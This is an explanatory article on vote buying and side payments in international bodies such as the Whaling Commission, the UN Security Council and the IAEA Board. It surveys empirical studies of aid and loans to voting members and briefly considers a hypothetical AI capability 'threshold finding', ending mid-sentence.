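# Vote buying and side payments in international bodies that rule on contested findings

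## What counts as buying a country's vote

Vote buying between states means that one government gives another something of value, or withholds it, to change how the other votes in an international body. The inducement is usually a side payment, a benefit outside the matter under vote, such as aid or a loan. Vote buying is legal between states, although the same conduct inside most countries would be bribery or election fraud. *International Vote Buying* (Lockwood 2013) found no general rule of international law against buying or selling votes, and no group of states that had ever pressed for one, since rich and poor governments both gain from the practice.

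On 4 July 2000 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that regulates whaling, voted in Adelaide on a proposal from Australia and New Zealand for a whale sanctuary in the South Pacific. The proposal failed by 18 votes to 11 because it needed three quarters of the votes cast (Greenpeace, 2000). Dominica, a Caribbean island state, voted against it, although its cabinet had decided to abstain. Atherton Martin, the minister for the environment and fisheries, resigned the same day and described the cabinet's decision in a letter excerpted in Greenpeace's *Dominica Held Ransom by Japan over IWC Whale Sanctuary Vote* (2000). Martin blamed Japan, which leads the pro-whaling camp. Japan had paid for one fish-processing plant in Dominica and promised to help build two more. According to Martin's account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the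 world's whales*, Japan threatened to withdraw the money for those two after the cabinet chose to abstain.

Both governments denied it. Dominica's commissioner said that the vote followed a policy principle and accused Martin of trying to destabilise the government. A Japanese spokesman argued that Japan helps 150 or more countries, so if aid bought votes, 150 countries should be supporting Japan at the commission. That doesn't answer the charge, which concerned one threat to one project. But Martin was a past president of a conservation group and Greenpeace was campaigning for the sanctuary, so neither was a neutral witness.

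The letter makes this case useful. Whether a government sold its vote depends on how it would have voted without the money, and governments seldom leave a record of that. If Martin is right, Dominica would have abstained but voted no because of Japan's threat, so Japan bought its vote. If the cabinet had always meant to vote no, or changed its mind because of whale biology, Japan did not buy the vote, however much it spent on fish plants.

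Legal scholars define vote buying a little differently. Lockwood includes exchanges of something valuable for a vote or decision that concerns the wider community of states, but excludes money that a diplomat keeps personally. Eldar (2008), in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*, counts any benefit that a state makes conditional on a vote for a particular outcome. Under both definitions, a government that pays for a vote it would have received anyway has still bought it, whereas the counterfactual test counts a vote as bought only if the payment changed it. This stricter test suits bodies that rule on disputed facts, where the worry is that payments change the ruling. It is also harder to apply, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the payment. Eldar uses a similar comparison to judge whether a trade did harm, and concedes that such estimates always involve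 some speculation.

A changed vote does not always change the result. On Martin's account, Japan bought Dominica's vote, but if Dominica alone had abstained, the count would have been 18 to 10, still well short of three quarters. Five of the eleven countries that voted against would have had to abstain for 18 votes to be enough (18 to 6 is exactly three quarters).

### What resembles a bought vote

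Rewarding a friend looks the same from outside. Israel gives the Federated States of Micronesia technical help with farming and health, and Micronesia votes dependably with Israel at the UN. If Micronesia would do so anyway, Israel is thanking an ally. Lockwood points out that the difference disappears for anyone who thinks that buying friendship is as good as buying votes. The counterfactual test offers no quick way out here, because the relevant comparison is with a Micronesia that has gone without the aid for years. (The aid studies, which track money to elected members of the Security Council, run into the same difficulty.)

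Recruiting new members is a more unusual case. An official from Guinea told undercover reporters in 2010 that the country had little interest in whales and had joined the whaling commission because Japan persuaded it to. If the persuasion included money, the payment gave Japan votes that would not otherwise have existed. Opponents of whaling also recruited members. Between 1978 and 1982, in the run-up to the vote for a moratorium on commercial whaling, the commission grew from 17 members to almost 40, and the newcomers included landlocked Austria and Switzerland.

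In a vote trade, or logroll, one state supports a second on issue A and gets its support on issue B, in the same body or a different one. Eldar distinguishes this from vote buying. In the autumn of 1990 the United States wanted the Security Council to authorise force against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait. Four members (Colombia, Cuba, Malaysia and Yemen) threatened to hold up the resolution by pressing for action first on their own draft criticising Israel. Washington promised to negotiate in good faith on that draft if they waited. The war resolution, number 678, passed on 29 November, and three weeks later the United States voted for Resolution 681, which condemned Israeli practices. The Washington Institute's *Negotiating in "Good Faith"* (1990) described that vote as the first payoff. The bargain avoided the delay, but Cuba and Yemen still voted against the war resolution, as the Los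 Angeles Times (1990) reported. A government gives up a position on another issue each time it trades votes, which limits it more tightly than an aid budget limits vote buying.

The definition covers some threats. When a donor threatens to end a benefit, Eldar treats continuing the benefit as the price of the vote, and Dominica's two fish plants fit that description. Eldar excludes direct coercion, which is a threat to do something that international law does not entitle a state to do. In practice, a successful offer requires the buyer to make a new payment, while a successful threat only requires a government to continue its existing payments.

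A payment changes a government's vote without changing what it believes about the matter, whereas persuasion with evidence changes the vote by changing the belief. The distinction is rarely so clear in real cases. In December 2014 the Security Council voted on a draft that demanded an end to the Israeli occupation of Palestinian territories within three years. Democracy Now!'s *UN rejects Palestinian resolution after US Israeli maneuvering* (2014) reports that the US secretary of state, John Kerry, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, both called Nigeria's president, and that Nigeria decided at the last minute to abstain. The draft fell one vote short. Netanyahu later called the leaders of Nigeria and Rwanda, which also abstained, to thank them, according to The Times of Israel's *PM thanks African leaders for thwarting Palestinian UN bid*. A caller can make an argument, make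 an offer or just remind the other person of an old friendship, and outsiders can't tell which without a record of the conversation.

### How three bodies count votes

The Security Council is the 15-member UN organ that can impose sanctions and authorise war. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats. The General Assembly elects the other ten, the rotating members, for two-year terms without immediate re-election. Chapter V of the United Nations Charter requires nine affirmative votes for non-procedural decisions, including those of the permanent members. In practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, so only a permanent member's vote against it is a veto.

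An elected member's vote decides whether a resolution passes only when exactly eight other members are in favour, one short of the nine required, and that hardly ever happens. In *The Political Economy of the United Nations Security Council*, Vreeland and Dreher counted 1,517 resolutions that passed between 1966 and 2006. These received 14.3 votes on average, and three received exactly nine. Governments that pay elected members may therefore be paying to guard against a close vote or to make support look broad.

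The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates some of them, and the General Conference, where every member state sits, elects the rest. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seventy years of quarrels over who gets those seats, including a 1999 amendment that is still not in force. The Board decides most questions by a majority of members present and voting, and a member that abstains does not count as voting.

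An abstention has a different effect in the Security Council than on the IAEA Board. The United Nations record of the Council's December 2014 vote shows 8 in favour, 2 against (Australia and the United States) and 5 abstentions. Seven members withheld a yes, five of them by abstaining, and seven is the smallest number that can keep a resolution below the nine votes it needs. A ninth vote in favour would have made the American no a veto, so Nigeria's abstention mainly spared the United States from casting one. In June 2011, the IAEA Board reported Syria to the Security Council over an alleged secret reactor with only 17 of its 35 members in favour. Six voted against, 11 abstained and one was absent, according to Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims*.

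Two votes on Iran had more support. In September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its nuclear obligations with 22 yes votes, including India's (IAEA, 2005). In September 2026 it reported Iran to the Security Council with 23 yes votes (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The last column below applies each body's voting rule to the other's counts. Council votes need a simple majority of votes cast, ignoring vetoes, and Board votes need three fifths of all members, or 21 of 35.

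| Vote | Yes–no–abstain | Result | Under the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, Israeli occupation, 2014 | 8–2–5 | Failed | Passes easily |
| IAEA Board, Syria, 2011 | 17–6–11 | Passed | Fails by four votes |
| IAEA Board, Iran, 2005 | 22–1–12 | Passed | Passes with one vote to spare |
| IAEA Board, Iran, 2026 | 23–3–8 | Passed | Passes with two votes to spare |

To someone buying votes on the IAEA Board, turning a yes into an abstention is worth half as much as turning it into a no, because it narrows the margin by one vote instead of two. The Syria resolution passed 17 to 6. To defeat it, Syria's friends would have had to turn six yes votes into noes, for a result of 11 to 12, or eleven yes votes into abstentions, for a 6 to 6 tie.

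The 2026 count excludes one member that could not vote because it was behind on its dues, as the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) explains. Someone else could have paid those dues. After Australia lost an election for a Security Council seat in 1996, its UN ambassador alleged that other states' arrears had been cleared on the understanding that they would vote a certain way.

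The General Assembly gives each of the 193 UN members one vote. Important questions need two thirds of those present and voting, other questions need a simple majority, and the resolutions are mostly recommendations. Giving every state an equal vote helps create a market for votes. Eldar observes that small states hold a great deal of voting power over matters they care little about, and a payment is worth more to a poor country than to the rich one that makes it. Buyers can check how a country voted on an Assembly or Council resolution because both bodies vote openly, but Assembly elections use secret ballots. The IAEA Board meets behind closed doors and publishes no official tally, but a buyer with a seat on the Board can see the show of hands.

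### Abstentions, late payments and unspoken offers

A paid abstention is a bought vote whenever the state would otherwise have voted yes or no. In the UN Security Council, an elected member that switches from yes to abstention hurts a resolution as much as one that switches to no. Paying an elected member to abstain instead of voting no adds no yes votes, but paying a permanent member to do so removes a veto. China's abstention in 1990 allowed Resolution 678 to pass. Washington had lobbied for that abstention, but the thesis *United States, China, and the Diplomacy behind the Persian Gulf Crisis*, which draws on archives in both countries, casts doubt on whether American persuasion was the reason for it. If China would have abstained anyway, Washington's offers did not buy its vote.

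Money paid a year after a vote can still have bought it if the government expected the money when it voted. A surprise reward cannot change a vote already cast, though it may lead other governments to expect rewards for later votes. Delay mostly makes vote buying harder to detect, because anyone who compares aid and votes within a single year will miss the payment, and the government that sold its vote may have left the Council by the time the money arrives.

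An offer can also be unspoken. In early 2003, when the United States was seeking Council votes for a resolution on Iraq, Angola's ambassador spoke of the country's long-standing requests for help with rebuilding. "No one is tying the request to support on Iraq," the ambassador said, but added that it was all happening at the same time. The White House denied offering any quid pro quo. Under a counterfactual definition, what each side intended and expected matters more than whether anyone made an explicit offer. It would be vote buying if the United States held out aid to win the vote and Angola would have voted differently without it. It would not be vote buying if Angola merely guessed at a reward that the United States never meant to give, even though the guess could have changed its vote.

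### When the vote is on a fact

Most votes in these bodies are policy decisions about what to do, whereas a finding settles what the body will treat as true. The IAEA Board has handled the two separately in the case of Iran. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Board reported the breach to the Security Council in a separate resolution in September 2026, and the Council decides what to do about it. Findings are seldom purely factual, since "non-compliance" also applies a legal standard, but they depend on evidence more than a vote for sanctions has to.

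Eldar's defence of vote trading is strongest for what he calls preference-decisions, where each state may properly vote its own interests. Trading lets a government that cares a great deal outbid one that hardly cares, so the result reflects how strongly each feels. But strength of feeling has no bearing on a factual question, such as whether a building in the Syrian desert was a reactor. For judgment-decisions, where states owe a duty to the common good, Eldar offers a different defence: a "benevolent" buyer may pay a self-interested minority to stop blocking a good decision. That could happen with findings too. A government that knows the evidence is sound but has a gas contract with the accused state might vote for an accurate finding if someone compensated it for its losses.

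Even then, the payment makes the vote less informative. Vreeland and Dreher argue that publics and governments without privileged access to intelligence about security threats use Security Council votes to judge whether an action deserves support. Outsiders can use a finding by the IAEA Board in much the same way. *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, in Arms Control Today, reports that diplomats from countries that abstained in the Board's vote on Syria called the case for referral too weak, because the agency had concluded only that the site "was very likely" a reactor. An honest abstention like this tells outsiders that the evidence left a government unconvinced, but a paid one looks identical and gives them no such information. Buying a policy vote makes the body do something it would not otherwise have done, and buying a finding also puts a false statement of its members' judgment on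 record. Others act on recorded findings, often without reopening the question. The 2026 resolution on Iran, for example, cited the 2025 finding and sent it on to the Security Council.

A threshold finding would be a formal decision that an AI system has reached the capability level at which an agreed halt begins. As with the IAEA Board's findings, governments would vote on technical evidence that many of them could not check themselves, and the result would have large consequences. No international body has the power to make such a finding; a body with that power exists only in draft AI agreements. Any account of how a state might buy votes against a threshold finding is therefore an inference from nuclear, trade, shipping and UN cases. The closest of these is the IAEA Board, which rules on states' nuclear obligations and has never had to rule on what software can do.

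## Aid and loans to rotating members of the Security Council

Rotating members serve two years and then have to leave, so economists can use aid records to compare what the same country received with a Council vote and without one. If aid rises when a country takes its seat and falls when it leaves, donors probably gave the extra money because of the seat. Nobody can observe how the country would have voted without the money.

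Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, made this comparison for developing countries. They used US economic and military aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid from 1960 to 2001, and left out the permanent members and every country the World Bank classed as high-income in 2003. Their US aid data covered 5,425 country-years, and the country held a Council seat in about 6 percent of them.

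Kuziemko and Werker found that a country received 59 percent more US aid and 8 percent more UN aid while it sat on the Council. They compared each country with its own average, after allowing for worldwide changes in aid from year to year and for regional trends. Members received more than four times as much US aid as non-members, but that gap overstates the effect of a seat because the countries that win seats tend to receive a lot of American aid anyway.

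Neither average is precise. The 59 percent is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 150 percent. The 8 percent is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The better evidence comes from comparing years by how much the Council mattered. Kuziemko and Werker measured this by counting New York Times articles that mentioned both "United Nations" and "Security Council", then sorted the years into three roughly equal groups. Members received no extra US aid in the years with the fewest articles. In the years with the most, which include the start of the Korean War and the Gulf War, their US aid rose by nearly 170 percent and their UN aid by 53 percent, both significant at the 5 percent level. Governments start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they can hardly arrange to be on the Council during a crisis.

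The 170 percent figure depends a good deal on how the regression handles countries that got nothing. It uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so Kuziemko and Werker entered $1 for a country without aid. The smallest actual amount in the data was about $13,000, so a country going from nothing to that amount counts as a 13,000-fold increase. When they dropped the country-years without aid, the rise in the busiest years was about 40 percent. That is still significant, but the new estimates also show members receiving about 40 percent less than usual in the quietest years, which vote buying doesn't obviously explain.

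They also followed aid year by year around each term. The percentages below convert their estimates into changes from a country's usual level.

| Year | US aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Before the election year | −4% | 0% |
| Election year | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the Council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | +19% |
| First year after leaving | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after leaving | +16% | +4% |

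US aid differs significantly from its usual level only in the election year and the second year on the Council, and UN aid only in the second year. UN aid falls back more slowly, perhaps because the UN figures record money paid out and the US figures money committed.

The rise in UN aid is odd, because the Council doesn't control the agencies that distribute it. Kuziemko and Werker examined the five largest agencies separately and found a significant rise only at UNICEF, the children's fund, whose aid to members rose by 63 percent in the busiest years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American, and they concluded that the United States was probably using the agency as a second channel for aid. Donors earmark some of their contributions for particular projects, so the United States may have been directing where its own money went. The UNICEF finding is the weakest of their results,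 because they tested five agencies and the estimate for the UN Development Programme, a rise of about 25 percent, is too imprecise to distinguish from UNICEF's.

### Votes, attention or rising standing

Kuziemko and Werker compare vote trading with two explanations for the aid that don't involve buying votes. A seat might draw donors' attention to a country's needs, or a country's rising standing in the world might bring it both the seat and the aid.

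Rising standing is the easier explanation to dismiss. Standing builds up over years, so if it were the cause, aid would climb before the election and stay high after the term, and aid does neither. A sudden change, such as a new government friendly to Washington, could make aid jump, but the friendship would then have to cool just as the term ended. Rising standing also wouldn't explain why members' aid rose mainly in years when the Council was busy.

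It is harder to rule out that members receive more aid because they get more attention. Kuziemko and Werker argue that donors who had discovered a country's needs would not forget them as soon as it left the Council. But publicity fades, and a member's problems are probably most visible in the years when newspapers cover the Council most. The timing of the aid and its larger rise in busy years therefore fit a burst of attention almost as well as vote trading. The UNICEF result doesn't help much in telling the two explanations apart, because a children's fund is a natural way to respond to a need that donors have only just noticed.

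Council members might receive more aid because they are more visible or because they trade their votes for it. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how members voted, since a member that opposes Washington is as visible as one that supports it. Kuziemko and Werker chose not to use votes because governments usually know each other's positions before a vote, so the record leaves out proposals that nobody brought for fear of losing. They measured payments instead, which can show that the United States thought the votes were worth paying for, but not that it changed any.

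### Loans from the IMF and the World Bank

Powerful governments can also reward Council members through lenders they help run. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends foreign currency to governments, usually in instalments that depend on economic reforms, and the World Bank finances development. Larger economies have more votes in the IMF. In 2008 the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom together held nearly 40 percent of the votes.

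In *Global Horse Trading*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008) examined 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries had an IMF programme in 34 percent of the years they spent on the Council and in 28 percent of other years. Accounting for lasting differences between countries reduced the gap from six percentage points to about four. The finding also held when the researchers reran the analysis with many combinations of economic and political controls, a test that few findings about IMF lending pass.

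Council members also got easier terms from the IMF. Their programmes carried about three fewer conditions than the average of 21 for other borrowers, although this estimate uses data from only 38 countries between 1997 and 2003. Their loans were no larger. In a companion study, *Development aid and international politics*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) found a similar pattern at the World Bank, where Council members received more projects but not larger loans.

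Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland give three reasons why the United States would go through the IMF when it has its own aid budget. Other shareholders bear part of the cost. Loans paid in instalments provide leverage, because the IMF's board can hold up the next one. The IMF also provides political cover, since few voters follow its board's decisions.

Unlike studies of aid, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland's study of IMF programmes found no larger effect of Council membership in the years when the Council was most in the news. Only the first year of a term had a significant effect, whereas US aid peaked in the second. The three suggest that the IMF's big shareholders want a new member to owe them a favour before anything important comes up, which would explain arranging a programme early, whatever is on the Council's agenda. But they didn't test this explanation, and without it the lack of a larger effect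 in busy years counts against vote trading.

IMF lending during the Cold War is also evidence against the attention explanation. The link between Council seats and IMF programmes held only for countries outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and those countries' votes were the most open to offers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most Warsaw Pact countries did not belong to the IMF for most of that period and could not have borrowed from it however they voted.

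### Rewards for voting with the United States

The best evidence against the attention explanation comes from data on how members voted. In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues collected every vote cast on 2,530 proposed Council resolutions between 1946 and 2015, including 230 that a permanent member vetoed and 41 that fell short of a majority. They divided rotating members into those that never voted against the United States in a given year and those that did at least once. The table compares each group with countries that were not on the Council.

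| Source of money | Never voted against the US | Voted against the US at least once | Is the gap significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aid | +42% | +1% | Yes |
| IMF loans | +51% | −20% | Yes |
| World Bank loans | +51% | +16% | No |

None of the changes for members that had opposed the United States was statistically significant. Those members had also served on the Council and appeared in the same news reports as the others, so if donors were responding to newly visible needs, they should have helped both groups. Attention is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results on US aid and IMF loans. For the World Bank, the results for the two groups are too similar to tell.

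The two findings on loans can both be right because the studies measured different things. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, who found that Council members' loans were no larger, compared the size of IMF loans only among countries that borrowed. Dreher, Lang and colleagues included countries with no loan, so their 51 percent figure combines a better chance of getting a loan with any increase in its size.

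Without accounting for how members voted, their data show that a seat raised US aid by about 18 percent, far below the 59 percent Kuziemko and Werker found. The later study covers more recent years, leaves out military aid and counts money paid out instead of money committed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, 59 percent looks high as an estimate of the increase an average rotating member can expect.

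"Never voted against" is also a loose test of support. A member that abstained while the United States voted yes still counts as voting with it, as Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby (2025) explain in *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid*, a draft paper that reuses the data. So some members of the well-paid group may have done nothing to help an American resolution pass.

A larger difficulty is that governments choose how to vote. A country whose relations with the United States are improving might both vote with it and receive more aid, without either causing the other. Dreher, Lang and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing countries whose General Assembly votes had aligned similarly with those of the United States the year before. In that comparison, the estimated rise in US aid was about 33 percent, and the loan results barely changed. They concede that they can't rule out other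 differences between members that vote with the United States and members that don't. The money that went to members voting with the United States could have been payment for their votes or a reward to governments that would have voted that way anyway, as Micronesia may do in its votes for Israel.

Dreher, Lang and colleagues think the United States values unanimity enough to pay for votes that rarely decide the outcome. They cite research in which unanimous Council support raised American public backing for the use of force by 6 to 10 percentage points.

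### Paying friends directly and others through lenders

Dreher, Lang and colleagues argue that the United States chooses between paying with its own aid and paying through the IMF and the World Bank based on how the payment would look at home. American aid is easy to trace to the president. Few people object when it goes to a friendly government, but aid to an unfriendly one gives the president's opponents something to attack. Decisions inside an international lender are harder to trace, and a president can blame its staff or other member states for an unpopular loan. The recipient government may also prefer to get the money through an international lender if its own public distrusts the United States.

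The "dirty-work hypothesis" predicts that friendly council members get direct aid from Washington and others get loans from the multilateral lenders. Washington needs other shareholders' cooperation to use the lenders this way, and too much interference would ruin the reputation for independence that makes them useful as cover. A president should therefore turn to them only when direct aid would be politically damaging.

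To test this, Dreher, Lang and colleagues first counted a country as a friend if it had received any US aid two to five years earlier. Friends that always voted with the United States on the Council got significantly more US aid but no significant increase in loans. For countries outside that group, the pattern reversed. Their US aid did not rise, but their IMF loans more than tripled and their World Bank loans rose by more than 150 percent. These loan estimates are very rough because only about 20 percent of country-years in the data had no US aid. A finer measure of friendship, based on voting alignment in the General Assembly, gave the same pattern with a smaller effect. IMF loans roughly doubled for the countries least aligned with the United States.

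They also checked two banks where Washington has less influence than at the IMF or the World Bank. One was the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and the other was the Islamic Development Bank, to which the United States doesn't belong. Neither lent more to Council members that voted with the United States. This is a good check because a country that needed more money, or had become a better borrower, should have received more from these banks too.

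Bangladesh shows this pattern. In 1979, while it was on the Council, it began to vote against American positions more often in the General Assembly, and its US aid fell. IMF loan commitments to Bangladesh rose from nothing to $85 million that year and $400 million the next. In December 1979, it supported a Council resolution that called on Iran to release its American hostages.

Individual cases can be used to support different explanations, as Tanzania's has been. Tanzania joined the Council in 1975 and entered its first IMF arrangement the same year, which Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland present as a sign that the IMF rewards Council members. The IMF told the Washington Post that the oil crisis explained the loan. Dreher, Lang and colleagues instead use Tanzania to illustrate rewards through direct US aid. The IMF loan was only about $10 million, while US aid tripled from $38 million to $116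 million, as their theory predicts for a friendly country.

Foncillas and colleagues also consider which party controls Congress. A president needs Congress to approve aid, so direct payments should be easier when the president's party controls both chambers. In those years, Council members that never voted against the United States received 62 percent more US aid. When the other party held at least one chamber, the increase was only 3 percent. World Bank lending showed the opposite pattern, rising 67 percent under divided government and 6 percent otherwise. The extra aid went to countries friendly to the United States and the extra loans went to other countries, as the dirty-work hypothesis predicts.

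This helps explain why a president would take the trouble to work through the World Bank. But the evidence is thin, because Foncillas and colleagues have only 161 cases of a rotating member going a year without voting against the United States, and they divide these both by who controlled Congress and by how friendly the country was. They also leave out the IMF, whose loans they consider a poor substitute for aid because they are rarer and larger, and governments seldom want one unless they are in a financial crisis. If that is right, the IMF half of the dirty-work hypothesis needs a better explanation of how a government with no crisis would be paid.

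### Who wins the seats

All of these studies assume that the timing of a country's Council term has little to do with its need for aid or its relations with donors. If that assumption is wrong, whatever won the country its seat might also have brought in the money. Bashir and Lim (2013) raised this doubt in *Misplaced Blame*, which disputes Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith's argument that a Council seat harms the countries that hold it, especially non-democracies. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reasoned that aid given for votes lets leaders reward their supporters without relying on taxes. Bashir and Lim found that members did badly even when their aid had not risen. They suggested that a seat might make a government less afraid of international punishment, or that the way countries reach the Council might be biased in some unnoticed way.

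They suggested that selection might be biased but did not identify the bias. This possibility weakens studies that compare members with other countries over several years more than it weakens Kuziemko and Werker's, which shows the same country's aid rising around its election and falling after it leaves the Council. To explain that pattern, a hidden bias would have to follow the same timing.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013) replied that governments can be paid with loans instead of aid. Nigeria's aid fell after it won a seat in 1977, for example, but its foreign debt grew from 4 percent of national income in 1976 to 20 percent in 1981. Measuring aid alone could therefore miss some payments, but counting loans makes their theory harder to refute, since a country can borrow for many reasons unrelated to its vote.

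Aid could distort elections more directly if the permanent members helped their own clients onto the Council. Both the seat and the extra aid would then be favours to clients. Earlier studies found little sign of this, according to *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (Uzonyi, 2025). Uzonyi found that donor countries were more likely to win a seat the more aid they gave. In its 1998 campaign for a seat, the Netherlands handed out laminated cards showing how much aid it gave.

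This hardly weakens the estimates of what members receive, because the countries that give substantial aid are mostly rich, and Kuziemko and Werker left rich countries out. It does suggest that money can influence Council votes before a term begins, by helping to decide which countries win seats. Only about a quarter of Council elections are contested, so much of that influence would have to occur within the regional groups that put candidates forward.

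### How much money, and what the studies leave out

The sums are small. Kuziemko and Werker estimate that a developing country on the Council gains an average of $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN, rising to $45 million and $8 million in the busiest years. The American figures match the percentage increases applied to the sample's average US aid, about $26 million a year. A few large recipients raise that average, so a typical member probably gained less.

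This is weak evidence that the payments are too small to change any government's mind, because most of the votes they might have influenced were worth little to the buyer. Kuziemko and Werker cite Barry O'Neill, who calculated each member's power in the Council from how often its vote would be decisive. By his calculation, each permanent member has 19.6 percent of the power and each rotating member has less than 0.2 percent. A price of $16 million a year for one member's vote, which is hardly ever decisive, is a poor guide to the price of a decisive vote. Besides aid, a member might also receive an IMF programme, which was worth roughly $600 million on average in Dreher, Lang and colleagues' data, although the borrower has to repay it.

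The research also concentrates on one buyer, the United States, which Dreher, Lang and colleagues chose partly because it has long had the largest aid budget. They point to separate work on Japan and China. According to *Strategies of a rising power* (2025), some scholars find that Council members receive more Chinese aid and investment, but the literature as a whole is inconclusive on whether China rewards them as the United States does.

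Very few studies examine trade concessions to Council members, and none of the estimates above includes them. Aid and loans are easier to study because lenders and donors publish comparable figures for many countries over decades. A lower tariff, an export licence or a larger import quota may be worth more to a government than $16 million, but its value is harder to calculate and it may not appear in any budget. A government that received one of these for its vote, but no extra aid, would appear in the studies to have received nothing.

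## Whether the money changes the vote

The extra US aid for Security Council members that vote with Washington could be payment for votes or help for friendly governments. In *Sincere or Strategic?*, Carter and Stone (2010) compare this to a long-running debate over whether campaign donations buy votes in the US Congress or just go to members who already share the donor's views.

The four states below are invented. Their aid and votes would be public. The last two columns show how often each state would vote with the donor if it had no hope of aid, a rate nobody can observe.

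| State | Aid per year | Votes with the donor | Without aid, if a friend | Without aid, if bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | $20 million | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| C | $40 million | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| D | $60 million | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Aid and voting are perfectly correlated here under either explanation. If the states are friends of the donor, its $120 million changed no votes. If the donor bought their votes, State D would agree with it only 20 percent of the time without the money. Adding a hundred similar states would make the estimate of the correlation more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

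Other data could distinguish states whose votes are bought from friends that already agree with the donor. If a budget crisis made the donor cut everyone's aid, bought states should drift back towards 20 percent, while friends should go on voting as before. If the donor cares about only a tenth of the votes, a friend will tend to agree with it on the rest too, whereas a state that votes for money has no reason to. A rival donor on the other side of the question would also help, because a state that changed sides should then gain money from one donor and lose it from the other. Governments' UN speeches are another possible source. The abstract of a talk for the PIPC 2019 Conference proposes using them to predict votes, on the hypothesis that the predictions will be worse for states that depend on aid.

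A weak correlation between aid and votes wouldn't rule out vote buying. A careful buyer spends its money on governments that would otherwise vote against it, so aid can go to opponents. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (Chiou, Hug and Høyland, 2020) reports that Woo and Chung (2018) found signs of this after the Cold War, when US aid tended to rise for countries whose votes had moved away from Washington's.

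### Japan's aid and the whaling votes

The International Whaling Commission has donors on opposing sides and some members that switch between them. *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel 2015) used the commission's votes from 1991 to 2006 to test whether aid responded to how members voted. Japan led the pro-whaling side throughout, and the United States, the United Kingdom and France opposed it. Of 163 proposals, the United Kingdom voted with Japan on four and the United States on two. Some poorer members switched to Japan's side, and other poor countries with no whaling tradition, such as landlocked Mongolia and Mali, joined the commission and voted with Japan. By 2005, 25 of the commission's aid recipients, about 65 percent, were on Japan's side.

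Dippel counted a country as pro-whaling in any year when it agreed with Japan on more than three quarters of proposals. Dippel measured how each donor's aid to a country changed after the country moved to Japan's side, then compared the change in Japan's aid with the change in the other three donors' aid. A country that became needier or more prominent should have received more from all four. Something other than the whaling votes could explain the results only if it raised Japanese aid and lowered Western aid at the same time. Two earlier studies had linked Japan's aid to whaling votes, but Dippel found that neither result held after standard corrections, which include comparing each country with itself over time.

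In years when a country voted with Japan, it received about $11 more aid per inhabitant from Japan and, on average, $8 to $12 less from each of the other three donors. Japan's aid averaged about $7 per inhabitant across all recipients. The extra Japanese aid hardly changed when Dippel controlled for income, population, trade and how often the country agreed with each donor in the UN General Assembly. General friendship with Japan is therefore a poor explanation for the extra aid, since it should have shown up in General Assembly votes too.

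The next table shows when the aid changed and by how many dollars per inhabitant, compared with its level more than five years before the country joined Japan's side.

| Year | Aid from Japan | Aid from each opposing donor |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before joining | 0 | −9 |
| One year before | 0 | −12 |
| Year of joining | +6 | −12 |
| One year after | +9 | −14 |
| Two years after | +18 | −18 |
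| Three or more years after | +18 | −19 |

Japan's aid to a country rose only after the country had joined Japan's side, and only the increases in later years are statistically significant. This timing is consistent with Japan promising aid in return for votes. Western aid, however, had already been falling for about three years before countries joined Japan's side. Once Dippel controlled for that trend, the additional fall afterwards disappeared, although there was still some evidence that Western donors punished countries that were already members. Countries may have joined Japan's side because they were losing Western aid and wanted another donor.

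Dippel had no random event that pushed some countries to Japan's side, and argues that one would be of little use because a vote that changes by accident doesn't need buying. But without such an event, it remains possible that a government decided to move closer to Japan for its own reasons, changed its whaling votes as one of several friendly gestures, and received aid for the relationship as a whole. This is hard to believe of a landlocked country with no other obvious interest in whales, but more plausible for the five small Caribbean islands that contribute most to the Japanese result, since islands have their own reasons to care about fishing and the sea.

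Dominica, one of the five, agreed with Japan on every proposal Dippel counted from 1997 to 2006, including in 2000, when Atherton Martin resigned over its sanctuary vote. If Japan did threaten to stop paying for the fish plants, the threat kept both Dominica's voting and its aid unchanged, so the method would miss it. The sums are also small. For a country of about 70,000 people, roughly Dominica's size, $18 a head is $1.3 million a year.

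### Rewards and punishments in the General Assembly

The United States has an official policy of using aid to buy votes in the General Assembly. Since the mid-1980s, US law has required the State Department to list the votes that matter to the United States, and the aid agency USAID to consider countries' records on those votes. Nearly all resolutions pass comfortably, so the money can usually do no more than make the United States look less isolated.

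On these important votes, democracies sided with the United States 41 percent of the time, and other countries did so 29 percent of the time. Carter and Stone (2014), in *Democracy and Multilateralism*, reject the explanation that democracies share American values, because a vote reflects both what a government wants and what it expects to happen to its aid. A government that votes against the United States may strongly oppose the American position, or it may not believe that it will lose any aid.

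Their model has two steps. A government votes with or against the United States, which then decides whether to reward its support or punish its opposition. Call the chance of a reward *r* and the chance of punishment *p*. Voting with the United States is then worth

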